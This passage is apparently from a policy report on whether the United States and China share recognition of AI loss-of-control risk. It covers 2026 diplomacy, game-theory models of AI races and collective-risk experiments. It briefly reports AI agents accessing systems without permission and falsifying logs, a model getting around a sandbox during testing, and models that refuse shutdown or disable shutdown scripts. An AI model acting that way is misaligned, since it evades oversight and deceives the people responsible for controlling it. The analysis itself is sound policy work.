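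The government receiving a signal also has to believe it, and this rule plainly did not convince Beijing that Washington shared its fears. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. It could still help an agreement, though it was not designed to, because it requires data centers to find out who owns the companies that rent large amounts of computing power from them. Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would need the same records.

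### The 2026 incidents as a test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from American laboratories accessed external systems without permission. The incidents were close to a natural test of how governments respond, because every government received the news at about the same time and none had chosen the timing. In the following weeks, any officials who had accepted the danger only in words had a reason either to act on it or to ignore it.

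The EU had the advantage of a law already in force. OpenAI reported the July break-in to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for advanced models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The same analysis cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Under California's SB 53, for example, the state could have demanded a report only by arguing that the falsified logs were deception of the kind the law covers, because the break-in injured nobody.

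Trump took Washington's most visible steps in September, more than two months after the break-in, when he agreed to the incident channel with China and signed the accord with the companies. Neither step placed a binding duty on an American laboratory. The executives had called for slower development earlier that month, so the accord may have been a response to them as much as to the incidents.

China also responded mostly with statements and documents. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, NDTV reported. In September, the standards committee updated its framework to cover models that refuse to shut down, although a new version was already due that month. France took the matter to the Security Council, where Britain called for rigorous testing.

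These responses show concern, but a government that saw AI only as a new type of hacker would also have wanted reports, tests and a hotline. An order to suspend a model until its developer could show that people were able to stop it would be much stronger evidence that a government was worried about losing control of AI, but no government is known to have issued one.

A few weeks is too little time to pass a new law, so the governments that acted slowly may yet do more. But they heard of the incidents largely by luck. Britain learned in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around a sandbox because a British government institute happened to be testing the model. If the same thing had happened inside Moonshot, China's guidelines on agents would not have required the company or the Chinese government to tell the British or American government.

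## Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency channel for AI in November 2023 and agreed almost three years later to set one up. The two sides also partly switched positions. American diplomats raised runaway AI at the first formal talks, in Geneva in 2024, and the Chinese delegation dismissed the concern. By November 2026, Xi was asking for AI to stay under human control, while American officials talked about military decisions and unspecified "guardrails".

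### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, two weeks after both governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times described the meeting as the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies, and they authorized further talks in Switzerland. It is unclear which dangers the leaders discussed, so the meeting is not evidence either way about their views on loss of control.

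The Americans raised concerns about runaway AI at talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation came with high hopes. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed the concerns as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. The two sides announced no agreement. The witnesses may have been mostly American, and negotiators tend to blame the other side for a failed meeting. But China complained publicly after the talks about American restrictions on its AI industry, which fits their account.

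Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." He also said they were less convinced than Americans of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to them.

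Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could change Chinese officials' minds if they found the danger abstract, but better evidence would not be enough if they suspected a trap. A government can believe in a danger and still think that a rival designed the remedy to keep it behind. China's standards committee published its scenario of AI seizing control only four months after Geneva, so some Chinese experts found the idea concrete enough to describe. That slightly favors the trap explanation, though the diplomats in Geneva may not have talked to the experts.

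Americans are also suspicious of China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks it fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose a different goal. The Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Many in Washington now believe that the deals on cybersecurity and on China's entry into the World Trade Organization hurt American companies.

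Each side therefore has a reason to discount what the other says about the danger. Remler suspected that Chinese officials were posing when they played it down, and the Chinese apparently suspected a trick when American officials emphasized it. This makes common knowledge of the danger hard to create, because even a sincere statement may look like a bargaining tactic.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader commitment. The narrower version, which The Standard also reported, allows a military to use AI to detect incoming missiles and advise a president on how to respond, as long as a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

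The Lima understanding did not cover loss of control in the strict sense. Neither leader gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance. Sullivan still valued it as "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not very interested. Little further cooperation followed for a year and a half.

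### How Mythos brought the Americans back

The American position changed within weeks in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health care systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that by early May the two governments were quietly discussing reviving the emergency channel. "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter," a senior administration official told reporters before Trump left for Beijing.

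Mythos gave Washington a reason to talk to Beijing that did not depend on AI escaping human control. If an American company could build such a model, Chinese companies might soon do the same. In an April memo, the White House science office had already accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models and strip out their safety protections. Analysts quoted before the summit said Trump and Xi shared worries about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons, all areas where AI can do enormous harm even while people fully control it.

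The change was also narrower than it looked. Because of Mythos, the White House seems to have accepted that it needed a phone line with China, but not that it needed to limit American AI laboratories. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that month that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything.

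Accounts of what the leaders agreed in Beijing vary. On May 15, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported, without naming a source in its opening, that the two countries would establish shared guardrails for advanced models. Trump confirmed on the flight home that guardrails had been on the agenda, along with sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but The Next Web judged his remarks more a procedural signal than a policy. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

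Guo wanted AI to serve "the progress of human civilization" and did not mention people losing control of it. His version is the safer guide to what the two governments agreed, since both confirmed the dialogue but neither published any guardrails. Two months later, Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details.

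Chow also reported an argument for the dialogue from Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu said that talking to Chinese officials showed Americans where China was going with AI and where it was failing. Without such talks, she warned, the United States would lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it." Her argument may well persuade a skeptical member of Congress, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicions about the talks and give Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

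### The readouts of September and November

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent part of the weekend before the Washington summit working on the incident channel with Chinese officials, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The summit produced the channel and a "super intelligence" dialogue. Two months later, Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit.

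After such meetings, each government usually publishes its own readout. Negotiators probably agreed on any phrase that appears in both, while a phrase that appears in only one mainly shows what that government wanted people to hear. The table compares what each side reported about AI. The American entries for November come from spoken remarks.

| Subject | White House, September | Xi, September | US officials, November | Xi, November |
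|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of talking | Exchange views on "risks and benefits" | Discuss risks and benefits | "Joint guardrails" (Trump) | Closer communication and coordination |
| Danger | "SI incidents" | Misuse and abuse | AI "may be too super" (Trump) | Safety risks |
| Human control | Not in the lines on AI | AI development "always under human control," at the welcome ceremony | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | AI always under human control |
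| Incident channel | Agreed | Not in his reported remarks | A direct channel for serious incidents (Bessent, before the summit) | Not in his reported remarks |
| Rivalry | Not in the lines on AI | Use each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other | "Whoever wins SI wins" (Trump) | Not in his reported remarks on AI |

In September, the closest match was "risks and benefits," which is too general to commit anyone to a view of what the risks are. The White House added "incidents," which could cover an AI system that escapes control, but also a power failure at a data center. Xi proposed working together against misuse and abuse, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Both are things that people do with AI. Neither government named loss of control in its account of the September talks, and the two used different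 names for the technology.

Xi's remarks on human control became slightly stronger between the two summits. In September, he made them in a speech at the White House welcome ceremony. In November, according to Global Times, he told Trump during their meeting that their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He also dropped the phrase "the development of AI," which had made the September version sound like a call for governments to steer the industry. The November remark reaches level 2 at most, like his July speech in Shanghai, because he gave human control as a reason for coordination but did not describe how humans might lose it.

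Three days before the November meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and Beijing protested. Yet neither China's readout of the meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese officials had used export controls to change the subject from runaway AI in Geneva, but in Shenzhen they publicized human control instead. Xi may still have complained about chips in private, so the readout shows a change in China's public emphasis but not necessarily in its goals.

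Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference on November 20, the day after the meeting. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. "Too super" might mean that AI could escape human control, or only that it is too good at hacking, so the remark counts as level 1 at most.

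He was just as vague about how far he would go. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That condition would rule out a pause and probably any serious limit on the most capable models.

Domestic politics could explain Trump's change of tone just as well as a new fear of AI could. His party had just lost the midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed unlimited data center construction, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In Beijing, Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics, expressed a milder version of the suspicion that Sullivan described. He thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according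 to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

### The unwritten understanding on military AI

Bessent is the only source for the most specific result from Shenzhen. He told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." VOA reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. China's Foreign Ministry mentioned human control in its account but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz.

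Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. If Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and Trump agreed, an American official could fairly conclude that they had agreed about weapons, and a Chinese official could just as fairly say that Xi had only repeated his general position. But a general statement does not commit either military to anything specific, and no Chinese official has yet confirmed that the two leaders agreed to more.

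Bessent's words could describe at least two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing where to fly. He then spoke only of "major" actions, which might leave out most strikes. A commander could also claim human involvement after either approving an entire operation once or confirming every target separately. Late in November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

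Human approval can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. The United States is moving in the same direction. On September 30, its secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

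The two governments could acknowledge a shared danger in writing when they wanted to. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin released a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Leaders have endorsed that sentence since the 1980s, so it was easy to agree on. A new sentence about AI weapons would have needed more negotiation, which may be the only reason they didn't issue one.

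Even a written, verified version of the understanding would not be an agreement on superintelligence. It would govern which decisions armies hand over to AI, but the danger of losing control is that an AI system would make decisions nobody had handed over. Requiring a person's approval before any weapon fired could limit the harm an escaped system did, but it would not prevent the escape. Bessent made clear in the same interview that the understanding would not slow the race either, saying, "We must stay ahead."

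### What the dialogue and the channel are for

Bessent gave the fullest official explanation of the dialogue in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology."

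That last phrase is the closest the Trump administration has come to Xi's language on human control. It reaches level 1 at most, because Bessent did not describe how people might lose command, and he may have been thinking of weapons. His remark about testing is more useful, because developers test models to find out whether they resist shutdown. Sharing good tests would therefore help address loss of control even if neither government ever named the danger.

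However, a test of whether a model can break out of a closed environment also measures how good it is at hacking, and neither government wants to show the other its results. They could exchange test methods and keep the results private. That would make both countries' models safer, but neither government would learn how dangerous the other's models were.

The incident channel would be most valuable if an AI system from one country got into computers in the other. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might think it was deliberate. By calling, American officials could help prevent retaliation and tell Chinese engineers what to look for. Paul Triolo, the consultant who had described how the channel might work, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access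 to systems in either country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The government making the call would have to admit that a laboratory in its country had lost control of a system, and perhaps explain how. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of high tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A government could also order a cyberattack and then call to blame a rogue AI, so the other government would need some way besides the call to check the claim.

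Neither government has publicly said since September what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. It is also unknown who would answer a call, how soon after an incident the call should come, and whether failing to report an incident would break the agreement. Until the two governments settle these questions, neither could be shown to have broken it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be near the limit of what the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought a dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

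The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Around the beginning of December, Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend and that the two would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They will have to divide their time between AI and trade, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on January 10. Publishing the understanding on military AI or defining an "incident" would be better evidence of progress than a fourth friendly meeting.

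### The scientists' unofficial talks

Scientists from China and the West have discussed loss of control much more openly than their governments have. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, a few weeks before the Woodside summit. The organizers included Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, both computer scientists who have won the Turing Award. Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because the participants don't speak for their governments.

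In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for humanity and asked governments to prepare for emergencies together. Others have since joined in. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities in the days before the Washington summit.

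There is some evidence that these ideas reached officials. Bengio later led the scientific reports that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing statement, chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI. Six months after that statement, China's standards committee described an AI that copies itself and seeks power, and both behaviors were on the scientists' list of dangers. But researchers had written about both for years, so the committee could easily have found them elsewhere.

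The Geneva talks suggest that the dialogues had no quick effect. Two months after prominent Chinese scientists signed the red lines in Beijing, the Chinese delegation still treated runaway AI as nearly theoretical. No official in either country is publicly known to have credited the dialogues with a decision. Their influence on the incident channel is also doubtful, because the Americans revived that idea after Mythos, when they feared cyberattacks.

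## What formal models say about shared recognition of a danger

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. It can show what a government with a given belief about superintelligence would do if it followed its own interest, and so whether a shared fear would be enough to make two rivals hold back. It can't reveal what any government believes.

### How fear changes the game

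Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 6 points. The winner of the race gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If both race and people keep control of the superintelligence, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. If people lose control of it, both states get −100, whoever built it.

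Let p be the chance of that catastrophe when one state races alone. If its rival holds back, a state gets 6 by also holding back and expects 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p by racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing once p reaches (10 − 6) / (10 + 100), or about 3.6%. The table shows what each state expects at one level of danger below that threshold and one above it.

| | Danger of 2%, whether one or both race | Danger of 10% if one races, 12% if both do |
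|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 7.8 for the racer, −2 for the other | −1 for the racer, −10 for the other |
| Both race | 2.9 each | −7.6 each |

At 2%, each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (7.8 against 6) or races (2.9 against −2). Both therefore race and get 2.9, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. Both states accept that superintelligence could escape human control and agree on how likely that is, but they still race because the danger is too small compared with the prize.

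At 10% and 12%, a state no longer wants to race against a rival that holds back, since racing would give it −1 and holding back 6. But it still wants to race against a rival that races, since racing would give it −7.6 and holding back −10. This is now an assurance game, in which it is stable for both states to hold back or for both to race.

The outcome then depends on what each state expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 6q − 10(1 − q) from holding back and −q − 7.6(1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better only if q is at least 26%. Shared recognition of the danger thus removes the temptation to race against a rival that is holding back. The remaining problem is trust, which is easier to solve, but states that don't trust each other enough may still race.

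The more a state fears its rival, the more confident it must be that the rival will hold back before it does the same, so fear of the rival can outweigh fear of superintelligence. If the loser's payoff were -20 points instead of zero, each state would need to think the other had at least a 62% chance of holding back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived a general version of this result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American think tank RAND. They compared the shared harm from a hasty race with what a country expects to gain by speeding up while its rival stays cautious. Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets 0, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. Speeding up then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 3. If the shared harm is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's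 dilemma. If it is above 3, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual haste also remains stable, however great the harm.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the real race is already an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous. That claim depends on the sizes of the prize and the danger, which governments can dispute. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests that he sees a very large prize, but he has never said how large he thinks the danger is.

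Governments could also get out of the prisoner's dilemma without becoming more afraid. If the winner had to give the loser 2 of its 10 points, the threshold would fall from 3.6% to about 1.9%, so a 2% danger would be enough to make the situation an assurance game. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore partly substitute for fear, though the loser would have to trust the winner to keep the promise.

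### When the two sides see the danger differently

So far, both states have held the same belief and known that they share it. Real governments may each think that their own systems are safer. Suppose each state puts the danger at 10% if its rival builds superintelligence but only 3% if it does so itself. If the rival holds back, racing is then worth 6.7, compared with 6 for holding back too. If the rival races, racing is worth −1.65 on average, compared with −10 for holding back. Both states are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each believes that superintelligence could escape human control.

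Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the extra motive to build superintelligence first the "saviour premium." If a state expects its rival to build it regardless, the premium equals the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. In the example, this is 100 × 7%, or 7 points. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe would double the premium. The government that fears superintelligence most could therefore be in the greatest hurry to build it.

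Officials on both sides already sound a little like this. Bessent and China's state security minister have each described the other country's AI as a danger and their own country's strength as the answer, though both were talking mainly about cyberattacks.

A disagreement about the size of the danger can be just as damaging. Suppose one state accepts the 10% and 12% figures while the other puts the danger at 2%. The unworried state will race whatever happens. The worried state knows this and races too, because −7.6 is better than −10. In this game, convincing only one government therefore doesn't prevent the race. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the risks and benefits alike, and left differing perceptions to future work.

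Two frightened governments can also race because neither knows that the other is frightened. Suppose both believe the higher figures, but each thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other does. An unworried rival would race, so each government puts the chance that the other will hold back at no more than 20%. That is below the 26% each needs in order to hold back itself, so both race.

Suppose each government secretly learns of the other's fear, perhaps from spies. Each is certain that its rival is frightened, but assumes the rival still sees only a 20% chance that the fear is mutual. It therefore expects the rival to race, and races too. Even if each government then learned that its rival knew of its fear, both could still race if neither knew that the other had learned this. This is why theorists care about common knowledge, which removes the doubt at every level. Governments don't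 need to be certain, since 26% confidence is enough here, but doubt at any level could take their confidence below that threshold.

Common knowledge of the fear would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because racing would remain each state's best reply if it still expected the other to race. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the United States and China would need both common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify what the other was doing.

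### Why a promise may carry no information

Even if both states prefer mutual restraint, promising each other to hold back might not help, for reasons the economist Robert Aumann explained in 1990.

In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the other gets 8. Both would like to get 9, but a player who has decided not to cooperate still wants the other to cooperate, because 8 is more than 7. That player would promise to cooperate, and so would a player who meant it, so the listener learns nothing from the promise about what the speaker will do.

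The race has the same structure. At the higher level of danger, a state that holds back gets 6 if its rival also holds back and −10 if the rival races. A state that races gets −1 if its rival holds back and −7.6 if the rival also races. Either way, a state does better when its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it plans to race. Laboratory experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) support Aumann's view that agreements are fragile in games like this.

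Even if a state that prefers mutual restraint has no reason to lie, its rival doesn't know that it has this preference. A government that privately put the danger at 2% would get a payoff of 7.8 if it raced while its rival held back, and 2.9 if both raced. It would gain by promising restraint, and also by convincing its rival that the danger was 10%, since a rival that believed this might hold back.

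Governments therefore have good reason to suspect each other of exaggerating, since a sincere government and a cynical one would issue the same warnings. Chinese officials could reasonably have suspected a trap when American diplomats raised runaway AI in Geneva, because the Americans led the race and stood to gain from Chinese restraint whether or not they believed their own warnings. Only something like a costly signal could have shown that the Americans were sincere.

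In this game, a frightened government that pretends to be unworried makes its rival expect a race, the outcome it most wants to avoid. A government that mocks the danger is therefore somewhat more believable than one that expresses alarm, at least when it is addressing its rival. But Trump may well be addressing American voters and companies instead, and Chinese officials in Geneva may have been holding out for concessions on chips.

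Aumann's argument is about promises. Unlike a promise, a warning is something the listener can check. If American researchers report that a model disabled its own shutdown script, Chinese researchers can run the same test on a Chinese model without having to trust the Americans. Evidence that each side can reproduce may do more for common knowledge than another declaration, because it doesn't matter who has an interest in the result. Such evidence still wouldn't show that either side would keep a promise to hold back.

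### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

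The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 minus their "enmity." A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Every team in this model knows exactly how a lack of precautions leads to disaster, and knows that the others know. They still skimp on precautions. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, the model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

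| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.09 | 0% | 39% | 9% |

The danger is lowest when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by reducing safety, since it will probably be beaten anyway. If two teams learn that they are almost equally capable, either can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so both keep lowering their safety.

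Letting teams know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters. At full enmity, with a maximum capability of 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. At low enmity, it can reduce the risk, as in the bottom two rows of the table. Adding teams usually increases the risk. At full enmity, when nobody knows anything and the maximum capability is 1, five teams have an 80% chance of disaster instead of 50%.

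The row for an enmity of 0.09 corresponds to the payoffs in the worked example, where losing to a rival is far better than a catastrophe. That seems more realistic than an enmity of 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. A government that came to see loss of control as much worse than defeat would in effect move down the table. The risk would then fall in every column, but in two of the three it would stay above zero.

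In the model, a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about who is ahead. People sometimes cite this as proof that information in general makes a race more dangerous, but the model doesn't cover what happens when teams learn more about the danger itself. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, which is one more reason for governments to exchange test methods before results.

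*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, so that the state with the higher score usually wins but not always. In this version, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads are highly decisive, so the earlier warning about information is weaker. Openness helps because some states discover that they are far apart and then compete less. The United States and China might not get this benefit if China is close behind.

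### Whether enough fear would end the race

In the worked example, fear never leads a state to hold back when its rival is racing. Three recent models differ widely on whether greater fear would.

Tan argued that the size of a possible catastrophe would not affect when a state deploys. In his model, the state that deploys first gets most of the prize, but a catastrophe hurts both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. A state deploys as soon as the value of the prize reaches *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), where *I* is the cost of deployment, *S* is the loser's share of the prize and π is the chance that the system does what its makers intended.

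A small change to the example shows the same effect. Suppose the danger is 10% whether one state races or both do. Against a rival that races, a state expects −10 if it holds back and −5.5 if it races too. Racing is better by 4.5 points, and the gap would stay the same if the catastrophe meant losing 1,000 points instead of 100. Tan also predicted that smaller disasters would fail to slow the race. Events since the Hugging Face break-in only partly fit this prediction. No government is known to have suspended a model, but several company heads did call for slower development.

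The weak point in Tan's argument is the assumption that somebody will deploy whatever happens. He wrote about a race already under way and left out the case where both states hold back. If a state could prevent the catastrophe by holding back, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out of its calculation. A state's choice against a determined rival therefore depends on how much danger its own racing adds. In the original example, a second racer raised the danger from 10% to 12%. If it raised the danger to more than about 14.3%, a state would hold back even if its rival raced.

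Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Tan. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is safe. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even if the rival races. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a racing state wins, and measured the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning.

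In the model, when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and progress is fairly predictable, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so under these assumptions, enough fear of losing control stops the race without either state having to trust the other.

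A state that is behind needs to be more afraid before it will stop. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. By the same equations, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the cost passes about 1.4, but the laggard pauses too only above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), however, found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable would not use a risky technology unless it caught up first.

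Roussel and colleagues also argued that governments' fear is rising, which would bring a pause closer. This argument is much weaker than the paper's mathematics. They cited the Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order, but Trump has since revoked the order, and later summit declarations dropped the language about control. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Like the RAND researchers, they left disagreement between states about the danger to future work.

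*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most realistic of the three models, in which two rival companies can adjust their speed continuously. Fudenberg and Koh thought their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the leading company's AI gets further ahead of that research. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" are stable, where pacing means that both companies advance only as fast as safety research. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable.

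Racing stops being stable at high risk because the leader can reduce the danger by itself. The leader's AI determines how far the technology is ahead of safety research, so if the leader slows down, everyone is safer until the other company catches up. Tan's model does not include this possibility. Which model fits better may depend on how far ahead the United States is, since slowing down gains everyone a good deal of time if the lead is large but almost none if it is tiny.

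At intermediate risk, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, even when little is at stake. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the same leader would slow down too.

Under this kind of restraint, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing until they are level, so the United States would have to let China catch up. No American president has yet offered to do that. If AI gets too far ahead of safety research, the leader prefers to keep racing even in the cooperative version of the game, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long. A government that accepts the danger late may therefore no longer have a reason to stop.

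Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If companies can hide a new model for a while before they deploy it, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate risk, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. At very high risk, it can survive any delay, because a company that broke away would endanger itself too much to profit from its lead.

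## Experiments, crisis simulations and surveys

People don't always play games the way models predict, so researchers have paid volunteers to play games that test how they respond to a shared danger. Everyone in a group loses money unless enough of them make a sacrifice. These experiments are a good test of whether shared belief leads to cooperation, because the experimenter makes the danger common knowledge among the players.

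### Paying students to avert a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The chance of that loss was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the remaining ten.

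Half of the groups facing a 90% chance of losing their money reached the target, and the rest only just missed it. At 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. The groups at 10% had good reason not to pay, because a student who paid a fair share of €20 could keep at most €20, while a student in a group where nobody paid would keep €36 on average. At 50%, both amounts were €20. The target was clearly worth reaching only at 90%, where each student would keep €4 on average if nobody paid. Half of those groups still missed it, which fits the models' finding that enough danger makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it.

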